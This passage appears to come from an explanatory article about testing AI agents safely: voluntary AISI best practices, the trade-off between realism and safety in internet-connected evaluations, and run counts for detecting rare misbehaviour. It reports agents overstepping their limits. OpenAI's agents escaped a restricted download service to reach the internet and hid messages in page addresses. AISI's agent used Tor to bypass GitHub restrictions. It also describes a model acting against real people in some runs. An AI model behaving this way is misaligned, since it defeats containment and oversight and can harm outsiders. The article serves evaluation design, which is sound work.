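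Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, which addresses the mistakes that exposed real companies in its own incidents. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) aims to establish common industry practices that could later become formal standards. AISI argues that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. The proposals are voluntary, so AISI can revise them quickly as models change, but a developer under commercial pressure can also ignore them.

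None of these reforms removes the conflict between realism and safety. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Without access, evaluators can't test whether an agent would find a real email service that doesn't ask for a phone number, or how it would treat a stranger who got in its way. But internet access also means that the agent's actions may affect real people.

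The conflict gets worse as evaluators try to measure rarer behaviour. They need about 300 runs without a behaviour to conclude that its rate is plausibly no higher than 1 per cent, but a model that behaved as Mythos 5 did would act against real people or organisations, or otherwise go out of scope, in about 63 of 300 runs. Even a model that did so once in 1,000 runs would do it about 30 times in a test of 30,000. Evaluators therefore have to run their large tests in closed environments.

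OpenAI has built offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. Working offline is the safest choice, but an agent may notice what is missing, and the test can cover only simulated services.

Partial access is more realistic, but its limits are hard to enforce. OpenAI let its agents reach only an internal service for downloading software, but they used it to reach the rest of the internet. Letting agents read web pages but not post would not necessarily stop them from communicating, because OpenAI's agents also hid messages in the addresses of the pages they requested. AISI's agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

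A monitor that blocks forbidden actions as they happen would let evaluators allow somewhat more access. However, a blocked run shows what the agent tried to do, which is enough to measure propensity, but not whether the attempt would have worked.

Evaluators could also run the same tasks many times in a closed environment and a few times in an open one under close supervision, then compare the rates of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 20 per cent of the closed runs and in none of 40 open ones, the difference would almost certainly be real, and the closed test would overestimate the danger. But if the closed rate were 1 per cent, a model that behaved identically in both settings would still have about a two-thirds chance of completing all 40 open runs without misbehaving.
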